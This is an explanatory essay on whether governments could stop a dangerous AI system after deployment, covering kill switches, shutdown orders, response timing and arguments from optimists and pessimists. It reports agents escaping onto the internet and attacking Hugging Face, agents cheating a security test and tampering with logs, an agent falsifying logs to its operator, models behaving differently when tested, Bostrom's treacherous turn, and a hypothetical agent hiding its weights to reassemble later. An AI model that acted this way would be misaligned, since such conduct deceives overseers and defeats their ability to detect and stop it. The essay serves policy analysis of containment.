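# Whether Governments Could Contain a Dangerous AI System After Deployment

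## What containing a deployed AI system would involve

Containing an AI system means stopping it from doing further harm, by restricting it, shutting it down or cutting it off, and then confirming that it has stopped. A system counts as deployed once anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses it outside the developer's tests. The question of whether governments could contain a dangerous system after deployment mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It also concerns agents, which are programs that let such a model take actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money without a human approving each step.

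In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw two models from all users. In July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the open internet, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) discusses the two events together because neither stop relied on a law written for AI. The June order was an export-control measure, and Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion with its own defences.

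Stopping an AI system in use is a different job from approving it before release. An official reviewing a model before release must predict what it will do, but the developer still holds the only copies and nobody yet depends on it. After release, the official may have evidence of actual harm, but stopping the model may deprive users of a service, and there may be copies the developer cannot reach. A government can have the power to do one of these jobs without the other, or neither. On Perez's reading, the US executive order on frontier AI of June 2026 does not authorise compulsory approval before release or settle who may halt a system afterwards.

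A shutdown order is a legally binding government instruction to restrict, suspend or stop an AI system. A kill switch is any prepared means of quickly limiting or stopping one, from blocking a single account to closing a data centre. A government may lack the power to make a developer use its kill switch, or may issue a shutdown order that nobody has the means to carry out.

### Three dangers

Misuse is harm that people do with a system, for example by running scams with it. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined a more serious case, in which users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. Malfunction is harm from a system that fails at its job, such as an agent that erases a company's files. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the American research institution RAND, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness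 and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define loss of control as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, file loss of control under malfunctions. For containment it is better to keep it apart. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study of whether US officials could cut a system's electricity, give the reason: misuse and ordinary failure both have owners whom a government can order to act. A system that has slipped its operator may have no such person. (The line is less clean than it looks. A criminal who runs a downloaded model in secret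 is an owner too, but an order is little use until somebody finds him.)

Other definitions of loss of control are stricter about recovery. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and also counts cases where people passively hand control over. RAND's definition leaves open whether humans can regain control, which is useful here because that is the question in dispute. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts events by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard they are to interrupt. Its categories range from deviations, which are fairly easy to contain, to human extinction. The middle category, which it calls bounded loss of control, covers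 events that people could contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Most of the argument over government action is about this category.

Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak but supports continued monitoring, because ignoring a real risk could do far more harm than monitoring needlessly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause such a scenario. The July break-in does not overturn that judgement, since it was an intrusion that did not lead to a catastrophe. However, it fits the first half of RAND's definition and happened outside any laboratory simulation.

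### Four situations, and who could switch the system off

Who can stop a system depends on who holds its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.

A hosted model is the easy case because it runs on machines that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can block one customer, withdraw the model from everyone or change it for all users at once, and the cloud company or the data centre's operator can cut off the machines it runs on. In *AI Kill Switches*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) call whoever has technical control of a switch its "intervention owner" and warn that this may not be the company that built the model.

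That warning matters more when a developer licenses a model to run on a customer's machines. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no way to stop the adapted agent, which only the firm and the data centre's operator can do. In the scenario, the agent feeds the firm falsified logs while it gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, so the firm, which is best placed to stop the agent, doesn't know that it should.

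Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run copies outside the developer's control. No one can switch off every copy, because each holder controls only their own. Download sites can remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers. A determined misuser can still use a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that can be contained in a hosted model today may not stay containable for long. If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer may likewise be unable to switch off the thief's copies.

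The last situation is an agent running where its developer did not put it. An agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, the harness, which passes the model its instructions and carries out its actions. Who could shut the agent down depends on which part has moved. If only the harness has moved and it still calls a hosted model, the model's provider can cut the connection. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, objects that the harness could then connect to another company's model. If the model's weights have been copied, only the owners of the machines holding the copy can shut it down, and they may not know it is there. The July agents also reached more than one victim. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from a US congressman, reports that they used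 exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services.

### The six steps

In any of these situations a government that wants to contain a system has to get through the same sequence.

1. Detect. Somebody notices harm or danger: the developer's monitoring staff, a victim, a researcher. The authorities may hear of it through an incident report, a notice of serious harm or danger that a developer must or may send them. Somani and colleagues found that detection leans on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders.
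2. Attribute. Investigators work out which system is responsible, who runs it and on which machines. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.
3. Decide. Officials judge whether the danger is real, whether it is grave enough, and which measure would end it with the least disruption. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. Stix and colleagues fear that without an agreed definition people will cry wolf over minor events and also miss a warning shot, a limited accident or attack that could alert them before a worse one.
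4. Order. The authority issues a shutdown order to whoever owns the right switch, which means knowing who that is and how to contact them. A developer that acts of its own accord makes this step unnecessary.
5. Carry out. Engineers revoke the credentials, stop the model or cut the power. For one building or data centre this "could be trivially easy", as the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told USA Today. For copies scattered across many owners it is another matter.
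6. Verify. Somebody confirms that no copy is still running or waiting to restart.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains why governments should verify that no working copy of the system survives before they lift restrictions: a surviving copy would bring back the original danger. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical agent that splits its weights across a network of consumer devices and leaves behind a small program, which monitors the news for signs that the emergency is over and then reassembles the model. He says the model would run slowly, but the example shows why a lack of visible activity on the network is only weak evidence that containment has worked.

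Security teams already have a similar routine. Gruetzemacher matches his own stages (detection, verification, containment, neutralisation, recovery) to the standard US guidance for computer security incidents, though by "verification" he means confirming the incident before anyone responds to it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency response guide specifically for generative AI services in September 2025. A company defending its own network can often remove an intruder before identifying it, as Hugging Face could, but a government official who wants to stop the source must first know whom to order to act.

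### The race between the steps and the danger

Containment works only if these steps take less time than the system needs to do irreversible harm or to spread out of reach. Written out, with *T* for the time the danger needs:

*t*(detect) + *t*(attribute) + *t*(decide) + *t*(order) + *t*(carry out) < *T*

Both sides of the comparison start from the moment the danger begins, which may be well before anyone notices it. Verification happens after the system is stopped, so it isn't included in the total. But if verification finds a missed copy, timing continues while investigators return to attribution.

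The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the comparison behaves. The order itself takes no time in this example.

| Step | Time taken (invented) | Days since the danger began |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 days | 5 |
| Attribute | 5 days | 10 |
| Decide | 2 days | 12 |
| Carry out | half a day | 12.5 |

If a danger takes 30 days to become irreversible, the authorities finish with 17.5 days to spare. Each missed copy adds another 7.5 days of attributing, deciding and acting, so they have time for two further rounds, which would end on day 27.5, but not for a third. If the danger takes one day, the harm is complete four days before anyone detects it. A perfect kill switch would save half a day and an instant government decision would save two more, but finding out what is happening and whose system it is would still take ten days.

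In a real case, officials can deliberate while investigators are still tracing the source, so the total may be shorter than the sum. Harm also occurs during the 12.5 days, even when the stop comes in time. *T* depends heavily on the situation. If thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model, no time is left to prevent its spread by the time anyone discovers the problem.

*T* may also be shrinking. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new machines, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. In October, Colgan and colleagues wrote that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. They give no measurement, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but they are right that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than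 people can detect it and issue an order. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

When a danger develops too quickly for officials to respond, the remaining option is to decide on the response in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents among fast-interacting AI systems, modeled on the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Someone would still have to choose the trigger beforehand and accept the false alarms. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are poorly suited to the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power grids, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

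People who disagree about whether governments could contain a dangerous AI system largely disagree about the sizes of these quantities. One view is that governments would succeed because serious danger would become apparent while the systems still ran on machines that known companies control. Another is that governments would act too late because noticing the danger, tracing it and deciding what to do take longer than the harm or the spread. A third is that shutdown powers would fail or be misused. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, ties this worry to uncertainty about who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

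## The case that governments would step in and succeed

The optimistic view draws on writers who disagree about a good deal, including how much power governments should have. In its strongest form it is a chain of four premises:

1. Early failure: dangerous AI systems will go wrong in smaller, visible ways before any of them can cause a catastrophe.
2. Reaction: officials and voters will respond to those failures.
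3. Concentration: the largest models depend on a few identifiable companies and on large data centres.
4. Coercion: governments can force those companies and data centres to stop.

If all four hold, governments will stop the danger before it becomes catastrophic. Officials only have to notice a warning shot and then act against a few companies whose locations they know, without predicting the danger years ahead or understanding why a model misbehaved.

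### Sleepwalk bias

Governments may respond to a dangerous AI system more forcefully than forecasters expect. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argued that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, as if society would walk into the disaster asleep. For example, Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Other forecasters made the same mistake about environmental disasters, resource shortages and Y2K, the date fault that threatened computers at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks that most of these problems could have ended in catastrophe without determined action.

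He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that forecasters mix up predictions, which are what they would bet on, with warnings, which are what will happen unless somebody acts. A warning read as a prediction is too pessimistic, because somebody usually does act.

Schubert claims only that this is one reason to be less pessimistic, which other reasons could outweigh. His examples are mostly cases that turned out well, and a list that included the Second World War or climate change would be less encouraging. He also accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, either because they don't see it in time or because they can't act once they do. So his argument is weakest for threats that stay hidden. Believing the argument could also make it less true, since people who are confident that others will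 act may do less themselves.

Matthew Barnett applied the idea to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), objecting to what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" in many stories about AI disaster. In one story, an AI model is used to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Barnett quotes Schubert's answer that people understand oil spills and don't fear that one will lead to a wave of others, but would fear further harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. By late 2023, when AI had done little harm, the United States had an executive order on AI safety and Britain had held an international summit. Barnett took this as a sign that governments would regulate without waiting for a disaster.

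### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects to take decades. New methods can appear suddenly, but companies must then turn them into products, and organisations must change how they work to use those products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

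Organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a system that takes instructions too literally should fail first where the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also point to self-driving cars, where regulators could revoke a company's licence. They argue that the robotaxi company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence.

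They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, to controlling who gets powerful models. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and screening orders for synthetic DNA hinders would-be bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. Because resilience makes serious harm take longer to cause, it would help even if officials acted no faster.

Slow adoption protects much less against an attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), concede that someone who wants to cause harm need not wait for organisations to change their habits. The July break-in is even harder to fit this argument, because OpenAI was only testing the agents and no customer had adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, where adoption has been faster. *Warning Shots for AI Existential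 Risk* (2026) reports that an estimated 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which helps the military find targets. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the slow-adoption thesis altogether in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and denies that humans could control advanced AI without first giving it the right goals.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weakens the claim that governments could succeed because AI development is concentrated in a few companies. They say the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. If they are right, a government that wants to stop a particular capability by coercing those companies has at most a few months to act before publicly available models catch up.

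### Amodei's request for a power to block

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes giving governments more power over companies like his own. It compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they fly, and calls for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block its release or, more relevant to containment, reverse a release that had already happened.

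Amodei would limit the power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He would also make companies report serious incidents promptly and protect their model weights from theft. He thinks governments may need stronger measures for more dangerous future systems.

Anthropic's proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). President Trump's executive order of the previous week had only encouraged companies to share models with government testers before release. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026), suspected a market leader of trying to "freeze the market" to stay on top. Mueller conceded that this would be hard to prove, and a self-interested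 company could still be right about the danger.

Amodei's essay is mixed evidence for the optimistic argument. A government can coerce companies more easily when one of the largest asks for binding rules. But Amodei was asking for a new power, which suggests that he thought existing law fell short. Representative Ted Lieu later complained that the June order against Anthropic had used export law "awkwardly", though Anthropic still complied. Its compliance supports the premise that governments can coerce companies when the model is hosted and the company is in the US. It is little evidence that they could control a foreign developer or copies in private hands.

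Kapoor and Narayanan would require a strong justification for such a power. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's plan would go through Congress, so it meets the last concern, but it would restrict a developer for what its customers might do. Withdrawing a model after it has caused harm is easier to justify on these criteria than blocking one in advance. People who disagree about testing before release could therefore still agree that governments should be able to stop a system that has already done damage.

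### The political reaction in 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that building superhumanly capable AI with current methods would kill everyone. In August 2025, they saw no serious response from any government. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), they cite an unnamed policy adviser's impression that most of Congress didn't believe AI companies were really working on superintelligence.

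A year later that description fitted Congress less well. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down AI systems. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, presents the bill as a response to the disclosure. The optimists predict this sequence, in which a limited failure is followed by public disclosure and a cross-party proposal, all without a catastrophe.

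Polls that autumn found widespread alarm:

- In a Politico survey from mid-September, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would one day destroy humanity, as reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.
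- About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll described in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Support for stopping AI is weaker and depends on the question asked. Politico found 48% in favour of pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% in favour of continuing. Quinnipiac offered more choices, and 47% chose to slow down while only 30% chose to stop until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found a similar preference for slowing over stopping, partly because most respondents also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 58% of respondents on the left and 44% on the right favoured a pause. All these questions concern the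 development of new models. Support could be lower for a shutdown order, which would take away a service that people already use.

Public concern had also produced few federal rules. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reported in September that calls for federal action had led to little, that Trump favoured fast development, and that the House of Representatives was in recess until November. There is therefore strong evidence of alarm and proposed bills, but much weaker evidence of new powers that officials can use.

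### What if the first clear failure is the catastrophe?

The argument depends most on an early, visible failure, because the government reaction depends on it. Without one, governments could still coerce the companies and data centres, but officials would have much less reason to do so.

The failure also has to come early enough. Let *W* be the time between the first failure that alarms people and the first harm that nobody can undo, and let *R* be the time a government needs to give itself the means to respond. The argument requires

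*W* > *R*

This race differs from the one inside a single incident because *R* includes the time needed to pass laws and hire staff. On Amodei's figures, the margin may be small or negative. He says Congress can take several years to act, and that if present trends continue for another year or two, AI will probably be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He is hopeful because he thinks the public backlash has made lawmakers more willing to act quickly, which would shorten *R*.

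Barnett expects early failures because capabilities grow continuously and noticeably, so researchers will see what can go wrong in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. The July break-in supports him, because the agents did visible damage but did not wipe out humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise for the most dangerous systems, writing in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that "superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a much weaker system and may teach the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might argue that they must hurry to build better defences. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that danger need not grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way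 to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

Much depends on whether a capable system could hide its intentions until it had enough power to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI also helps to detect deception. That view may prove right, but the July break-in is poor evidence for it, since neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first that the agents had broken in. The claim that failures would come early is well supported for misuse and for malfunctions in systems like today's. It is much less certain for a system that is good enough at concealment to pass its tests, which is the kind pessimists fear most.

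If no warning incident came first, governments would have to act on argument alone. *Warning shots* (2026), a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that they might, because governments grasped the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and because a politician who believes that AI could kill everyone has a personal reason to act. Y2K is another example of people acting on a forecast, but it had a known date and a known repair. Advance concern about AI has mostly produced transparency laws, which California, New York and Illinois have passed and which may help officials see a danger but do not stop it.

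A warning shot can also fail to change anything. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions for an effective one, including that people feel the harm directly, that it comes suddenly, that they blame AI for it, and that a workable policy is ready. An AI-assisted pandemic might not meet the blame condition, because investigators may never establish where the pathogen came from, let alone whether a chatbot helped. Cyberattacks vary in how much attention they get. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, which led to queues, panic buying and White House involvement. But a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security community.

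The post concludes that an effective warning shot may never come, but by its definition an effective one must lead to restraints on the development of more capable AI. Containing one deployed system requires less than that. If a cyberattack led governments only to strengthen their defences and prepare shutdown powers, that response would fall short of the post's standard but would still improve the chances of stopping the next dangerous system.

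### Would the reaction be effective?

The response to COVID is the critics' best example of a reaction that missed its target. The pandemic drew the whole world's attention, yet Yudkowsky and Soares note that risky research to make viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025. Shocks also tend to advance plans that already exist. They add that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to.

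Optimists reply that governments learn. Barnett, for example, expects regulators to begin with imperfect rules and tighten them as evidence accumulates. In 2023 he estimated a 60 to 90% probability that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. He worries more about hasty rules than about having none, and notes that a 1998 US copyright law may have discouraged legitimate research on encryption. If governments tend to adopt whatever plan is ready after a shock, that is also a reason to prepare a good one, as Amodei and the sponsors of the kill-switch bill are trying to do.

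This reply works better for a narrow shutdown power than for AI policy as a whole. An official who orders a known company to withdraw a hosted model does not need to know how to make AI safe. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies and other bodies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and that the US government is not good at this.

Learning by correction also takes several rounds, and each failure must leave enough time for the next round. Barnett's forecast allowed twelve years, but Amodei thinks the most powerful systems could arrive in one or two.

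## The case that government action would come too late

People who expect governments to be late can accept much of the optimistic case. Officials might want to act and companies might obey, but the order could still arrive after the harm is done or the system has become impossible to stop. Three independent arguments support this conclusion. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a system behaves well until nobody can stop it. In the Collingridge dilemma, a society comes to rely on a technology before it knows the harms. The argument from speed and competition is that software acts faster than officials, while rivalry between states makes officials reluctant to act at all. Only the treacherous turn requires a system with aims of its own.

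### The treacherous turn

A system that understood its own situation might avoid the early failure that the optimists expect to alert people. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. A system whose aims conflict with those of its developers would do better to cooperate until they can no longer shut it down, because misbehaving openly before then would defeat its aims.

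Bostrom imagines how a good safety record could mislead a careful society. Driverless trucks and military drones cause some accidents, but the accidents become rarer as the systems get smarter. People conclude from the statistics that smarter AI is safer. When a much more capable system then passes its tests, they take this as further evidence of safety, even though a dangerous system that understood the tests would also have passed.

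An invented example shows how little such tests can reveal. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have bad aims, and 5 of those 10 can recognise and pass every test. The other 5 fail, and all 90 good models pass. Of the 95 that pass, 5 are dangerous, or about 5%. Testing has roughly halved the risk, but more tests of the same kind will never lower it further, because those 5 models pass them too. The same is true of good behaviour after release, which is the evidence a government would have about a deployed system.

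Bostrom also describes how the turn can happen without an initial plot, using an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so it is helpful and hides nothing. Later it becomes capable enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Every earlier test accurately described the system at the time. If people could still stop the AI when it discovered this option, it would have reason to conceal the idea for a while.

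Either way, the warning comes at the same time as the disaster or not at all, so governments have no time to prepare. But this argument assumes that the system's aims stay stable as it becomes more capable, that it knows people would stop it if they learned of those aims, that it hides them from everyone who looks, and that it eventually becomes powerful enough to win. If any of these assumptions is wrong, people may get a warning before the disaster.

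The best reply is that these abilities are unlikely to arrive together. Systems that conceal their aims badly should appear before one that conceals them perfectly, and people will catch some of them. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is not optimistic, but some of his evidence supports this reply. In October 2026 he said that the July break-in and similar incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. The agents had cheated to get a good mark in a security test and tampered with logs along the way, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) recounts, but investigators found out.

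According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano has also observed that models can tell when somebody is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit. One of the abilities that Bostrom's argument depends on now exists in some form, but researchers noticed it while the systems were still fairly easy to stop.

People may not make good use of such early failures. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that clear warnings may come, but they compare AI developers unfavourably with the engineers of Apollo 1, whose crew died in a launchpad fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behaviour becomes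 rare, without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the public to get used to such failures, because each escape attempt will be only slightly more competent than the last and will seem familiar.

Retraining may also remove the evidence of misbehaviour without fixing the underlying problem. Models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to the summary of Christiano's lectures in Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. If that is common, the period in which models hide their misbehaviour clumsily could be short. A government that withdraws a misbehaving model will have little basis for judging whether the replacement is safe.

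### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do. He wrote that by the time the harm is plain, changing the technology has become slow, hard and expensive (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). His examples included nuclear power, pollution and the car.

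Controlling a technology late is difficult because people have arranged their affairs around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and to go to particular people, whereas its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everybody. So by the time the harms are clear, the technology has organised defenders. For example, a hospital that uses an AI model to write its records hires fewer clerks, and after a few years nobody on the staff remembers the old procedure. A shutdown order would then disrupt the treatment of patients, although the hospital could have done without the model when it first adopted it.

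This dependence could build up quickly. Christiano cited a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made up of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. Infobae reports that AI systems completed about 40% of them acceptably by November 2026, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people take much longer to rely on AI for a job than AI takes to become able to do it. Still, the increase suggests how much work could move to AI before regulators have seen what goes wrong.

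Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of putting a mistaken decision right. A simple model shows why it matters to containment. Let *C* be the cost of shutting a system down, *H* the harm that a shutdown would prevent if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. An official who weighs only these quantities will act when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*

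If an AI system could cause $100 billion in harm, and shutting it down would cost $1 billion because few people use it, an official should shut it down once the danger is 1% likely. The official should wait until the danger is 30% likely if half the economy uses the system and a shutdown would cost $30 billion. Gathering the extra evidence takes time, so dependence on the system delays a response even when every official is competent and the kill switch works instantly.

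Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that Collingridge was concerned with more than the lack of early knowledge for which people usually cite him. He thought technologies were hardest to correct when they had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, as large AI data centres do. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which suppliers built enough power stations to be safe if high forecasts of demand came true, consumers then used the extra power, and the forecasts seemed correct. Companies that build data centres for expected AI demand could start the same circle.

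The dilemma can arise with any AI system that is useful enough for people to rely on and has some harms that are hard to foresee. The system does not need aims of its own. Societies have found coal-fired power stations hard to give up, even though power stations have no aims. Gruetzemacher counts overdependence as a form of accidental loss of control, in which people lose the skills they would need to manage without AI or can no longer agree to switch it off.

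However, governments have controlled entrenched technologies and withdrawn entrenched products from use. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the record since Collingridge wrote is much better than a strict reading of his dilemma suggests. Estimated US deaths from coal-fired electricity fell from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 after tighter controls. Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than its critics feared, partly because the risk is concentrated in a few facilities with several layers of protection. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide within days of its second fatal crash, in March 2019, although many airlines depended on it.

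Airlines could do without one type of aircraft because they had others. Users can likewise do without one AI model if the others don't share its fault. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, other companies' models stayed available. If all frontier models shared a dangerous flaw, a government would face something closer to grounding every aircraft, and these precedents would be much less reassuring.

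Harm can also accumulate before governments correct a mistake, as it did with leaded petrol. Genus and Stirling recount how one dominant expert's findings in the 1930s led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure to lead. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that regulation usually lags and then catches up, but counts this as success only where the damage isn't sudden or irreversible. Frontier AI also has all the features for which the article finds control hardest: newly identified kinds of risk, risks that depend on how people respond, and broad, loosely defined capabilities.

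The practical answer is to keep *C* low before an emergency. Collingridge recommended keeping alternatives available so that nobody relies on a single technology. Gruetzemacher proposes back-up arrangements for food, medicines and electricity, partly because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know it would be survivable.

### Software in minutes, law in months

An AI agent can take many actions in the time officials need to arrange a meeting. Gruetzemacher gives the example of automated systems that compete for resources and drain a financial market of cash, or a power grid of energy, before any human can intervene. Systems could do this without hostile aims or unusual intelligence, as long as they act at machine speed on something important.

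Legislation is slower still, and the problem gets worse if AI progress accelerates. Suppose that at the old pace of progress, three years would pass between the first alarming failure and a system that nobody could stop. If progress doubles in speed, lawmakers have 18 months. If it becomes ten times as fast, they have less than four months, while Congress, according to Amodei, can take several years. In an interview excerpted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano described data consistent with the pace of AI progress roughly doubling over the previous 6 to 12 months. He also takes seriously the possibility that AI systems that do AI research could compress ten years of progress into one.

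The June order against Anthropic showed that governments don't always have to legislate before they act. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira said the order was badly handled and reasoned, but welcomed it as proof that a government can halt an AI model. His co-panellist Prakash Narayanan agreed that the government has many ways to use its power, but worried that improvised measures would look selective and make technology companies distrust the government.

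Emergency orders are a good way around slow legislation, but they work much less well against fast-moving software, since just tracing the July agents took four days. Only automatic circuit breakers would act fast enough against harms that unfold in minutes.

### The fear of falling behind

Rivalry gives officials a reason to hesitate even when they have the power and time to act. Collingridge listed competition between companies, states or blocs among the obstacles to correcting a technology. Genus and Stirling explain that rivals who all imagine the same future compete to reach it first and stop considering alternatives. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano, in his second November lecture, mentioned the danger of doing without AI systems while other people, companies and nations use them. This pressure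 comes entirely from people, so it would exist even if the AI were a passive tool.

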